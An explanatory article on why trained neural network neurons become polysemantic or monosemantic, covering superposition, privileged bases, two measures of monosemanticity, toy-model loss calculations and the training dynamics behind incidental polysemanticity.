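# How Training Makes Neurons Polysemantic or Monosemantic

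## What polysemantic and monosemantic mean, and how they are measured

An artificial neural network passes its input through layers of neurons. Each neuron turns the numbers it receives from the previous layer into one number, its activation, using weights that start at random values. Training then adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Researchers work out what a neuron responds to after training, by looking at which inputs activate it, because nobody assigns it a meaning during training. Some neurons are monosemantic, meaning they respond to one recognisable property of the input, such as a curve at a particular angle. Others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties.

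The difference matters most to people who want to work out from the weights how a network produces its answers. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Zoom In* that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

### A neuron for cats and cars

The best-known polysemantic neuron is unit 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1, an image classifier. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on generating images that excite a chosen neuron, showed that this neuron responds to cats, foxes and cars, and listed it among neurons that represent "strange mixtures of ideas". Three years later, Olah and colleagues described its inputs as cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They found no subtle visual property common to all three, since the images that excite the neuron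 most contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, or shiny car fronts.

A neuron counts as polysemantic only if the things it responds to are unrelated. InceptionV1 also has a neuron that responds to dog heads facing left and to dog heads facing right. Olah and colleagues do not count this neuron as polysemantic, because both are cases of the same thing.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, traces the idea of polysemantic neurons to the neuroscience of the 1960s and, for artificial networks, to work by Geoffrey Hinton in the early 1980s. Neuroscientists use the term mixed selectivity when a neuron responds to several task variables or to their combinations. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) name a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues and the 2017 article as perhaps the first explicit reports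 of polysemantic neurons in image classifiers. Language models have such neurons too. Black and colleagues show one from GPT2-Medium that reacts to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions.

### Features and directions

Here, a feature means a property of the input that a network represents, such as "is written in French". This is a working definition, and the field has not agreed on a better one. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then "cat or car" is a feature and the neuron above would be monosemantic. If only properties that people understand count, the definition leaves out anything a network has discovered that people have not. Elhage and colleagues prefer to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would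 reliably give its own neuron, though they concede that this is slightly circular.

A feature can be spread across several neurons. The activations of a layer with two neurons are two numbers, which define a point in a plane. With 3,000 neurons, they define a point in a space of 3,000 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction in this space. When a feature is present, it moves the point along that direction, and when several features are present, their movements add up. Each neuron corresponds to the direction along its own axis.

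Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, "is written in French" and "mentions a dog", each either 0 or 1. In the simplest arrangement, the French feature has the direction (1, 0) and the dog feature has the direction (0, 1). A French text that doesn't mention a dog then gives the activations (1, 0). The first neuron responds only to French and the second only to mentions of dogs, so both are monosemantic.

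Rotating both directions by 45 degrees turns French into (0.71, 0.71) and dog into (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron's activation now depends on both features, so both neurons are polysemantic by the definition above. A mention of a dog lowers the first neuron's activation and raises the second's, while a French text raises both. The network has lost no information, because the directions are still at right angles. Multiplying the activations by the French direction and adding up the products gives 1 for a French text and 0 for any other, whether or not the text mentions a dog. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use this rotation to argue that polysemantic responses are a property of the coordinate system.

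A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, so a third feature has to overlap with at least one of the others. Reading one feature from the activations then also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is present. This error is called interference. Superposition makes some neurons polysemantic, because there are more features than neurons. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as the rotated layer shows, and the Alignment Forum post criticizes researchers and grant-makers for continuing to treat the two as the same thing. Its author still thinks superposition probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity in real networks, and acknowledges having no concrete demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in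 a real network.

### What makes the neurons' axes special

Asking whether a single axis of a layer is monosemantic makes sense only if the layer has a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from other directions. Without one, a network has no reason to line its features up with the axes. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents words. One can apply any invertible transformation to all the embeddings and undo it in the weights that follow. The model then behaves identically, but every axis represents something different, so whether a particular axis is monosemantic is an accident. Elhage and colleagues mostly reserve the word "neuron" for axes in a privileged basis.

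The most common reason that a rotation matters is an activation function that acts on each neuron separately, such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The ReLU doesn't change the unrotated layer above, because that layer's activations are never negative. In the rotated layer, an English text that mentions a dog has the activations (−0.71, 0.71), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0.71). The French readout then returns 0.5 instead of 0, even though the text contains no French. No other weighted sum of the two neurons would be right for all four combinations of the features either.

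A penalty on activations has a similar effect. If training adds the sum of the activations' absolute values to the loss, the penalty for a French text without a dog is 1 in the unrotated layer and 1.41 in the rotated one. For a text with both features, it is 2 in the unrotated layer and still 1.41 in the rotated one, so the penalty favours aligning features with neurons only if the two features seldom occur together. Penalising the sum of the squares would make no difference, since rotation leaves that sum unchanged. The absolute-value penalty encourages activation sparsity, which means that few neurons are active on a given input. This is different from feature sparsity, which is how rarely a feature is present in the data.

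There is some evidence, though not overwhelming, that the axes of real networks are special in this way. *Feature Visualization* notes that one early study of image classifiers found random directions as meaningful as neurons, while a later one found neurons interpretable more often. It also reports first-hand that random directions often look interpretable, but less often than neurons do. A privileged basis only encourages features to align with the axes, and they frequently do not.

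### Two measures

When an experimenter has made the data and so knows every feature, scoring a neuron is simple. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, switch on one feature at a time at full strength, record the neuron's activation for each, and divide the largest by the total:

rᵢ = maxⱼ hᵢ(Fⱼ) / (δ + Σⱼ max(0, hᵢ(Fⱼ)))

Here hᵢ(Fⱼ) is the activation of neuron i when only feature j is present, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero for a neuron that is never active. A neuron that responds to three features with 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, and to no others, scores 0.4. Jermyn and colleagues call a neuron monosemantic if it scores above 0.999, so its responses to all the other features together can add up to at most about a thousandth of its strongest response. They say the exact threshold is arbitrary, but it probably matters less than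 it might, because a group of neurons in the network whose scores they plot scores almost exactly 1.

The formula counts only positive activations, so it can score a polysemantic neuron as monosemantic. In the rotated layer, the second neuron responds with 0.71 to either feature and correctly scores 0.5. The first neuron also responds to both features, but it scores 1 because a mention of a dog makes its activation negative. For a task with negative inputs, Jermyn and colleagues added to the measure the neuron's response to each feature with the feature's sign reversed. Both neurons score 0.5 on that version.

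The second measure belongs to features. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the feature's direction, ‖Wᵢ‖ its length, and Wᵢ · Wⱼ the overlap between two directions, which is zero if they stand at right angles. The sum runs over all features, including i itself. One can read the result as the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself. A feature that overlaps with no other has capacity 1. Two features on one line, with the directions 1 and −1, have 1/(1 + 1), or 1/2 each. Three features at 120 degrees to one another in a plane overlap by −1/2, which gives 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or 2/3. The capacities in a layer can never add up to more than its number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues work with the same quantity under the name of dimensionality.

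The two measures come apart where they should. The table gives the response share in the amended version, which counts both signs.

| Arrangement | Strongest feature's share, each neuron | Capacity, each feature |
|---|---|---|
| Two features along two neurons | 1 | 1 |
| The same two, rotated by 45° | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two opposed features on one neuron | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| Three features at 120° in two neurons, one along an axis | 0.5 | 2/3 |

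A rotation changes the response share but not the capacity, so low capacity is a sign of shared dimensions, while a low share is only a sign of mixed neurons. Neither number measures whether the network uses the feature. Capacity also doesn't measure how accurately a later layer can read the feature back, which depends on the method of reading and on how often the overlapping features occur together.

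### Networks whose features nobody knows

Both formulas need a complete list of features, which doesn't exist for a network trained on photographs or text. The usual substitute, as Black and colleagues describe it, is to collect the inputs that activate a neuron most and check whether they fall into distinct groups. This relies heavily on the observer's judgment. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron that seemed, from a single generated image, to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. More varied images and a look through the dataset suggested that it responded mostly to the texture of fur, and one of the photographs that activated it was of a spoon.

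A researcher can also mistake a monosemantic direction for a polysemantic one. A comment under the Alignment Forum post imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and studies a direction that tracks entropy. Its activation rises when the system gets warmer and when two gases mix. The researcher doesn't see that both changes increase entropy, so they label the direction polysemantic.

Automation has not removed the difficulty. The same post cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model. Only 5,203 of the explanations accounted for more than half of the variance in their neuron's activation. An explanation can also fail because GPT-4 missed the pattern or because the neuron follows no pattern that fits in a sentence, so the other neurons, over 98 per cent, are not necessarily polysemantic. Another approach is to estimate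 the features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions, called latents. Researchers dispute how far the latents can be trusted.

### Shared words and shared meanings

A neuron in a language model can look polysemantic when it is simply responding to a word with several senses. For example, it may be active for "bank" in texts about both loans and rivers. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) set out to measure how much of the apparent overlap comes from this. They took 407 nouns and verbs with at least two clearly different senses from SemCor, a collection of sentences in which human annotators marked each word's sense. They formed four kinds of sentence pairs: same word and same sense, same word with different senses, different words with the same sense (synonyms), and unrelated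 words. For each pair, they compared the activations at the target words in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

In every model, activations were more similar for the same word used in different senses than for two synonyms. In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for synonyms. Ait Hou and Hwa divide this gap by the difference in similarity between the same word used in the same sense and unrelated words. A ratio above zero means that word form contributes more overlap than meaning does, and a ratio of 1 would mean that word form accounts for all of it. In GPT-2 the ratio falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, which fits the idea that early layers mostly represent the word and later layers increasingly represent its sense. Much of the early effect is already present in the input, since GPT-2's raw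 embeddings give a ratio of 0.71 before the first layer.

Ait Hou and Hwa found that, for neurons that a standard score flags as polysemantic, about 57 per cent of the input pairs that activate them share a word form. This figure applies only to inputs with ambiguous words, and they say it is not a general rate of inflation in counts of polysemantic neurons. When they correct the score, 6.5 per cent of the flagged GPT-2 neurons in one middle layer lose the label, and the average over layers is 10.4 per cent. They call this a conservative lower bound because the correction covers only the 50 neurons most closely tied to each word. The correction also needs sense labels, which most text lacks, and the comparison with synonyms was possible for 251 of the 407 words.

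Published counts of polysemantic neurons in language models are probably too high. Nobody has established by how much, but on present evidence about nine in ten of the flagged GPT-2 neurons stay flagged after the correction. Whether the others count as polysemantic depends on which features are listed, not on a mistake in arithmetic. For example, a neuron for the word "bank" is monosemantic if the list includes word forms and polysemantic if it includes only meanings. The overlap that survives the correction may be superposition, as Ait Hou and Hwa tend to describe it, but a rotated layer would produce it too.

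### The best representation and the one training finds

Even after the features and the measure are settled, "Why is this neuron polysemantic?" can mean two things. It can be about why a representation with polysemantic neurons has the lowest loss available to a network of that size, or about why training arrived at one, whether or not it is the best. Scherlis and colleagues address the first question by calculating the ideal division of capacity in a simplified network. Elhage and colleagues mostly trained small networks and looked at the outcome, and Shi and colleagues warn against assuming that Elhage and colleagues' diagrams show the optimum. Calculation alone cannot establish what training does. That requires inspecting the finished weights or checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

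Even very small networks can differ in how many of their neurons are monosemantic. Jermyn and colleagues trained networks with more neurons than features on the same task and changed only the learning rate, the size of the training steps. The networks reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, so something in the course of training, not the loss, determined which solution each network reached. Jermyn and colleagues are weakly inclined to think that the solutions lie in separate basins, regions of weight space from which training leads to the same kind of solution.

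The Alignment Forum post reports an informal check that supports the same conclusion. The tasks were tiny, such as computing absolute values, and had perfect solutions with one meaning per neuron. Small networks repeatedly got stuck before reaching them. Much wider networks reached zero loss, but their neurons were polysemantic.

This last outcome is called incidental polysemanticity. It arises from initialisation and training even though there are enough neurons for every feature. It can begin with a collision, in which two features are most strongly tied to the same neuron at the start of training. The random starting weights make some collisions likely, and Shi and colleagues cite work in which a penalty on activations, or noise, then keeps both features on that neuron.

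## When sharing a dimension lowers the loss

The most common explanation for polysemantic neurons is that a network has more useful features than dimensions, and fitting several features into one dimension can lower the loss more than leaving some of them out. Whether it does depends on how often the features occur, how much each one matters, and what the network has to do with them. For very small networks, one can calculate the answer.

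### A network that compresses its input

Elhage and colleagues study a network whose input is a list of n numbers, x, one for each feature. They generate the data themselves. Each number is 0 with probability S, the feature's sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The network multiplies x by a matrix of weights W, which gives a shorter list of m numbers, and then rebuilds the original list as closely as it can:

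x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i in the m-dimensional middle layer. The same matrix, transposed, reads the features back, and the bias b adds a constant to each output. The loss is a weighted squared error,

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts.

A feature can have its own dimension, share one with other features, or drop out. If it drops out, its direction has length zero and the bias supplies the same guess for every input, ideally the feature's average. Elhage and colleagues give an example with five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features are dense, the two most important ones get a dimension each and the other three drop out. At 80 per cent sparsity, the four most important features form two pairs, and the features in each pair point in opposite directions. At 90 per cent,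 all five features have directions, which point to the corners of a pentagon.

Without the ReLU, sharing a dimension never lowers the loss. The best linear network of this kind keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, sharing can lower the loss. If two features have opposite directions and only one is present, the readout for the absent feature is negative, and the ReLU turns it into 0, which is the right answer. The overlap does harm only when both features are present, and as sparsity increases, that becomes rare faster than the features themselves do.

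Overlap between vectors less than 90 degrees apart gives a positive error, which passes through the ReLU. A slightly negative bias can cancel small errors of this kind. The bias also weakens the real signals, so the vectors in the pentagon are somewhat longer than 1 to compensate.

### Two features and one dimension

A model has one dimension in which to represent two features, A and B. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and when present its value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Errors on A have weight 1, and errors on B have weight I, which is at most 1. Elhage and colleagues work out losses for this case in a notebook. The calculation below is independent of theirs but uses the same kind of data and the same loss.

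Suppose first that the features share the dimension, with direction 1 for A, direction −1 for B and no bias. The middle layer then holds A's value minus B's. If only one feature is present, the network returns both values correctly. If both are present, each output is off by the smaller of the two values. For example, if A is 0.7 and B is 0.2, the middle layer holds 0.5, and the network returns 0.5 for A and 0 for B, so both outputs are off by 0.2. The square of the smaller value is 1/6 on average, and both features are present with probability p², so the expected loss is p²/6 for A and Ip²/6 for B, or (1 + I)p²/6 in total.

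Now suppose the network keeps A and drops B. It returns A exactly. Its best constant output for B is B's average, p/2, and the expected squared error of that output is B's variance. The average of B's square is p/3 and the square of its average is p²/4, so the loss is I(p/3 − p²/4).

Sharing is better when

(1 + I)p²/6 < I(p/3 − p²/4)

Dividing both sides by p and multiplying by 12 gives 2(1 + I)p < 4I − 3Ip, which rearranges to

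p < 4I / (2 + 5I)

For two equally important features, the threshold is 4/7, or about 0.57, so sharing a dimension lowers the loss even if each feature is present in half of the inputs. If B has a tenth of A's importance, the threshold falls to 0.16.

| Importance of B | Arrangement | Loss at p = 0.1 | Loss at p = 0.5 | Loss at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B share | 0.0033 | 0.0833 | 0.2700 |
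| 1 | Keep A, guess B | 0.0308 | 0.1042 | 0.0975 |
| 0.1 | A and B share | 0.0018 | 0.0458 | 0.1485 |
| 0.1 | Keep A, guess B | 0.0031 | 0.0104 | 0.0098 |

For rare features, the loss from dropping B shrinks roughly in proportion to p, while the loss from sharing shrinks with p². So sharing always gives the lower loss once features are rare enough, as long as B's importance is above zero. If B's importance is low, features must be rarer before this happens, because most of the loss from sharing then comes from errors in A, and representing B reduces the loss only slightly.

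The threshold also depends on how well the network can guess a feature it has dropped. If it had to guess 0 instead of the average, dropping B would add Ip/3 to the loss, and sharing would give two equally important features a lower loss at every p below 1. Shi and colleagues work through a similar example in which a feature always has the value 1 when it is present. Sharing gives the lower loss below p = 1/2 if the network guesses 0. They note that guessing the average reduces the loss from dropping the feature. In their example, this lowers the threshold to 1/3.

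### The phase diagram

Elhage and colleagues mapped the same choice by training networks. They fixed A's importance at 1 and varied B's from 0.1 to 10. They also varied the frequency of both features, from every input to one in a hundred. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. This produced a phase diagram, which shows which state occurs under which conditions. When the features are common, B goes from being dropped to having its own dimension as its importance passes A's. When they are rare, A and B share a dimension over a middle range of B's importance, and this range widens as the features get rarer.

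Elhage and colleagues drew a second map by calculating the losses of three candidates: keep only A, keep only B, or give the two features opposite directions. Both maps have abrupt boundaries, and the researchers describe the switch as a phase change. They did the same for three features in two dimensions with four candidates, but left out the arrangement in which all three features share the plane at 120 degrees to one another.

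Comparing only a few candidates always produces sharp boundaries, because the best choice switches abruptly from one candidate to another. The true optimum can lie between them. For example, at I = 0.1 and p = 0.16, the two arrangements in the calculation above both have a loss of 0.00469, but shortening B's direction from −1 to −0.8 lowers the loss to 0.00445.

In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind reports an exact formula for the expected loss with two features, one dimension and no bias. He considered all possible weights instead of a few candidates, and found that the best weights change smoothly across part of the map. This explains why the trained networks' results look blurred around the point where the three regions meet.

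McGrath also found a region that the three candidates don't cover, which he calls the "confused feature" regime. When features are common and both are important, the best weights are close to 1/√2 for both A and B, so the features have the same direction instead of opposite ones. The middle layer then holds a multiple of A + B, and the network returns half the sum for each feature, so its output doesn't show whether a text has only A or only B.

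With equal importance, this arrangement has a loss of p/3 − p²/4, the same as keeping A and guessing B's average in the calculation above. McGrath's network has no bias, so it can't guess an average. Dropping B gives it a loss of p/3, which is higher than the loss from using half the sum. The confused arrangement also has a lower loss than opposite directions once p is above 4/7. The regime is therefore probably due in large part to the missing bias. It still shows that a neuron can respond to two features even when the network can't recover either of them.

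### Dividing capacity among many features

Comparing arrangements one by one becomes impractical with more than a few features. Scherlis and colleagues treat the problem as dividing a limited capacity, equal to the number of dimensions, D, among the features.

If moving a little capacity from one feature to another lowers the loss, the original division was not the best one. So in the best division, all features with a capacity strictly between 0 and 1 have the same marginal benefit, λ, which is the amount by which a little more capacity would lower the loss. A feature has capacity 1 if its marginal benefit is still at least λ when it has a full dimension, and capacity 0 if its marginal benefit is at most λ even when it has none. The argument doesn't depend on the exact formula for capacity, but it requires that extra capacity never increases the loss and that some set of weights exists for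 every permitted division.

Whether features share a dimension then depends on how the marginal benefit changes as a feature gets more capacity. With diminishing returns, the first half of a dimension lowers the loss more than the second half, so splitting a dimension between two similar features lowers the loss more than giving it all to one. If returns are increasing, the second half helps more than the first. Each transfer of capacity from one feature to the other then makes the next transfer more beneficial, until one feature has a full dimension and the other has none.

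### Why the threshold is a kurtosis of 3

To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues need a network whose loss they can write down. In their model, the desired output is a single number, the sum of all the squared features, each multiplied by its importance vᵢ. The network has D neurons, fewer than the number of features. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the features, and the network outputs the sum of these squares plus a bias. This network has to compute something from the features, whereas the network of Elhage and colleagues only has to store them and read them back.

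The features are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With the best bias, the expected loss is

(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where k is the kurtosis of the features, the average of the fourth power divided by the square of the variance. A high kurtosis means that a feature is usually close to zero and occasionally far from it. The first sum is the penalty for giving features the wrong strength in the output, and a dropped feature has strength 0. The second sum is the penalty for interference. If a neuron adds up two features before squaring, its output contains their product, which does not belong in the answer. The second sum counts every pair twice, once in each order.

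One neuron and two features of importance 1 are enough to find the threshold. If the neuron represents only one feature, the loss comes entirely from the missing one and equals k − 1. If it gives both the same squared weight n, the loss is 2(k − 1)(n − 1)² + 4n². This is lowest at n = (k − 1)/(k + 1), where it equals 4(k − 1)/(k + 1). That is smaller than k − 1 exactly when k + 1 is larger than 4, so sharing gives a lower loss when the kurtosis k is above 3.

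The formula for the loss also shows why this threshold doesn't depend on the number of features. At k = 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution, both sums have the weight 2, so an error in a feature's strength adds as much to the loss as an equally large error from interference. Above 3, errors in strength add more, so allowing some interference to get more features partly right lowers the loss. Below 3, interference adds more, and the best network gives a full dimension to each of the D most important features and drops the others.

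Suppose a feature is 1 with probability p/2, −1 with probability p/2, and otherwise 0. Its square and its fourth power both average p, so its kurtosis is p/p², or 1/p, which exceeds the threshold of 3 when p is below 1/3. At p = 0.1, the kurtosis is 10, and for the single neuron above, sharing reduces the loss from 9 to about 3.3. At p = 1/2, sharing increases the loss from 1 to 1.33.

The threshold in p depends on the distribution. If the feature is uniform between −1 and 1 whenever it is present, the kurtosis is 9/(5p), which is above 3 for any p below 3/5. Sharing can also be worthwhile in this model when the feature isn't sparse, as long as its kurtosis is above 3. For example, the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, has a kurtosis of 6 although its values are almost never exactly zero.

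For a kurtosis k above 3, a feature is not represented if its importance is below 2λ/(k − 1), gets its own dimension if its importance is above λ, and shares dimensions with other features if its importance is between the two. For example, a model might have three neurons and six features with a kurtosis of 10, where five of the features have importance 1. The formulas of Scherlis and colleagues then imply that the sixth feature is not represented if its importance is below about 0.32 and gets its own dimension if its importance is above about 1.9. Greater sparsity raises the importance needed for the sixth feature to get its own dimension, but never beyond 2.5.

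### Why the two models divide space differently

When Scherlis and colleagues trained networks on their task, the phase diagrams had the shape they had calculated. Features switched abruptly from dropped to dedicated at low kurtosis and moved gradually through sharing at high kurtosis. This also held when they replaced the squares with ReLUs or with GeLUs, a smoother alternative. The network of Elhage and colleagues behaves similarly overall, except that with six features in three dimensions, a feature can share its dimension even if it is orders of magnitude more important than the others.

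The reason is probably geometric. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions and found that, over a wide range of sparsity, the features formed opposed pairs, with a capacity of 1/2 per feature. Outside this range, they found triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, each with its own fixed capacity. Six features fit into three dimensions as three opposed pairs. Giving one feature its own dimension would leave two dimensions for the other five, too few for each to interfere with only one other feature. When Scherlis and colleagues gave the same network five dimensions for six features, which leaves room for four dedicated dimensions and one pair, the highly important feature no longer had to share.

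Scherlis and colleagues prove that if the capacities add up to the number of dimensions, the features fall into groups that don't interfere with one another. Within each group, the feature directions are spread evenly, with no direction in the group's space favoured over another. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe the same kind of structure using the eigenspaces of WWᵀ, each a subspace in which the matrix stretches every vector by the same factor. They use the symmetries within each eigenspace to classify the shapes that Elhage and colleagues found.

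Small groups can make neurons easier to interpret, because one can choose axes that each mix only a few features. In the squaring model, all the features that share dimensions form one large group, and each feature involves many neurons whichever axes one chooses. Two networks can therefore have the same number of features per dimension while one is much harder to interpret.

### From the best solution to a trained neuron

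Gradient descent may still miss the best solution. McGrath found that the loss can have two separate minima for the same sparsity and importance. Near a boundary in the phase diagram, the better minimum can have a much smaller basin than the worse one, so most random starting points may lead to the worse one. Elhage and colleagues had a similar problem when they packed five features into two dimensions, and had to train each network several times and keep the one with the lowest loss. They also discarded the worst network at each point in the phase diagram they made from trained networks, which biases it towards the optimum.

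The neurons also have no special role in either model. Elhage and colleagues' network applies the transpose of W directly to the middle layer, so rotating all directions together leaves every output unchanged. The same is true of the squaring model, despite its activation function, because a rotation doesn't change a sum of squares. Without a privileged basis, a feature can have a dedicated dimension without having its own neuron.

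Elhage and colleagues then studied neurons by adding a ReLU to the middle layer and training networks with ten features and five neurons. Many features lined up with individual neurons. As sparsity increased, the neurons in the best networks changed from monosemantic to polysemantic, and at some sparsity levels a single network contained both kinds. These networks were the best of 1,000 trained at each level, so they are also close to the optimum rather than typical results of training.

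Elhage and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this version. The added ReLU does not help copy the input, so the network learns to bypass it where possible. For example, if the neurons have a bias, training makes it positive, which keeps the activations in the range that a ReLU leaves unchanged. The team therefore switched to computing the absolute value of each feature, a task that needs the ReLU. One neuron can handle a feature's positive values and another its negative values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Features also line up with neurons on this task, and the networks can compute absolute values for features in superposition.

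## How training turns chance overlaps into polysemantic neurons

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) traces incidental polysemanticity to chance overlaps between features in the starting weights. Training then strengthens these overlaps. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report by four of the paper's six authors, derives the effect step by step.

### A tie between shared and separate neurons

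The network has n features and m neurons, with m at least as large as n. It is the compressing network of Elhage and colleagues without the bias, although it now has no need to compress anything:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx)

As before, Wᵢ is the direction of feature i in the middle layer. Its entry Wᵢₖ is the weight connecting feature i to neuron k. The middle layer has no activation function, so a neuron's activation can be negative.

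The training data consist of n inputs, each with one feature set to 1 and the rest set to 0, so no two features occur together. The loss is the squared error of the output plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the activations' absolute values.

When only feature i is present, the activations are the entries of Wᵢ, and output j is ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ). The output is perfect if every direction has length 1 and no two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. Giving each feature its own neuron meets both conditions. So does putting two features on one neuron with weights 1 and −1, because their overlap is −1 and the ReLU turns it into 0. A neuron can't hold a third feature this way, since two of the three weights would have the same sign.

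The penalty is also the same for these arrangements, because each feature activates one neuron with a strength of about 1 whether or not another feature uses that neuron. The total loss is therefore the same for a network with only monosemantic neurons and one full of opposed pairs. Sharing neurons helped networks that were short of dimensions, but here it has no effect on the loss, so more training wouldn't remove it. The number of pairs depends on the starting weights and the course of training.

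The two features in a pair share a dimension even while other neurons stand empty.

### Three forces on a feature's direction

With one feature per input, the loss is

L = Σᵢ [ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁ ]

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of the direction and ‖Wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of its weights' absolute values. Gradient descent moves each direction opposite to the slope of this loss. If t stands for training time, the direction changes at the rate

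dWᵢ/dt = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)Wᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)Wⱼ − λ sign(Wᵢ)

Differentiating also multiplies the first two terms by 4. *Incidental polysemanticity* drops this factor, which only changes the units of λ and t.

The first term, the feature benefit, lengthens the direction until its length is 1. The second term, interference, pushes apart any two directions less than 90 degrees apart and has no effect on other pairs. The third term, from the regularisation penalty, pushes every nonzero weight towards zero with the same strength, λ.

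The weights start as independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 1/√m. Every direction therefore has a length near 1 and is spread over all the neurons. The penalty must be at most about 1/√m, or it would drive all the weights to zero at once.

### Why one weight per feature survives

Leave interference out for the moment and consider one positive weight w of feature i. It changes at the rate

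dw/dt = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)w − λ

The upward push is proportional to w, while the downward push is the same for every weight. They balance at the threshold

θ = λ / (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)

Weights above θ grow and weights below it shrink. Negative weights follow the same rule with the signs reversed.

Suppose λ is 0.01 and the squared length is 0.9, so the threshold θ is 0.1. A weight of 0.15 then grows at a rate of 0.005, and a weight of 0.05 shrinks at the same rate. If the squared length rises to 0.95, θ rises to 0.2, and the weight of 0.15 starts to shrink too.

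The threshold keeps rising in this way until one weight is left. The length of the direction soon changes only slowly, which means that the feature benefit and the penalty nearly cancel in their effect on it. This gives

1 − ‖Wᵢ‖² ≈ λ‖Wᵢ‖₁ / ‖Wᵢ‖²

and putting it into the formula for the threshold gives θ ≈ ‖Wᵢ‖²/‖Wᵢ‖₁. This is an average of the surviving weights' sizes in which larger weights count for more, so it always lies between the smallest and the largest of them. With weights of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, for example, θ is 0.66, and both smaller weights shrink. Once a single weight remains, the threshold equals that weight and the process stops.

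The weight that starts largest is the one that survives. The penalty affects any two positive weights equally, so it cancels out of the difference between them, which grows at a rate of (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) times the difference. A weight that starts smaller therefore never catches up. *Incidental polysemanticity* calls this a winner-take-all dynamic.

How long this process takes depends on λ. When m′ weights of similar size remain, each is about 1/√m′, so their sum is about √m′, and the differences between them grow at a relative rate of about λ√m′. Halving the number of weights takes a time of order 1/(λ√m′), so each halving takes longer than the last. The last few eliminations take a time of order 1/λ, longer than all the earlier stages together. More exactly, the number of surviving weights stays near m until a time of about 1/(λ√m) and then falls roughly as 1/(λt)².

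Lecomte's short program *Numerical simulation of the sparsification of an encoding affected by feature benefit* simulates a single direction with 100,000 weights and a λ of 0.00001, without interference. It plots the number of surviving weights alongside the prediction of a formula, which gives about 94 survivors at time 10,000 and one at about time 100,000. The formula sets the constants to 1 because the theory gives only the order of magnitude.

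### Collisions

Interference decides whether two features can stay on the same neuron. At the start of training, the overlap between two directions is about 1/√m in size and as likely to be negative as positive. Only positive overlaps contribute to interference, and the n − 1 other features together push against a direction with a strength of order n/m. This interference is weak compared with the feature benefit when m is much larger than n, but the two are of the same order when m = n, so the argument is less secure in that case. Interference also shrinks positive overlaps exponentially during training.

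It matters again when most of the weights have fallen to zero and two features still share one neuron. If neuron k is the only neuron on which features i and j both have nonzero weights, their overlap is the product WᵢₖWⱼₖ.

If the two weights have the same sign, their product is positive and interference shrinks both, Wᵢₖ at the rate WᵢₖWⱼₖ² and Wⱼₖ at the rate WⱼₖWᵢₖ². With weights of 0.6 and 0.3, the larger shrinks at 0.054 and the smaller at 0.108, so the smaller usually reaches zero first. The direction that lost this weight is now shorter, which lowers its threshold and lets one of its surviving weights grow. *Incidental polysemanticity* calls a same-sign overlap a malign collision. It rarely produces a polysemantic neuron, because it removes at least one of the two features from the neuron.

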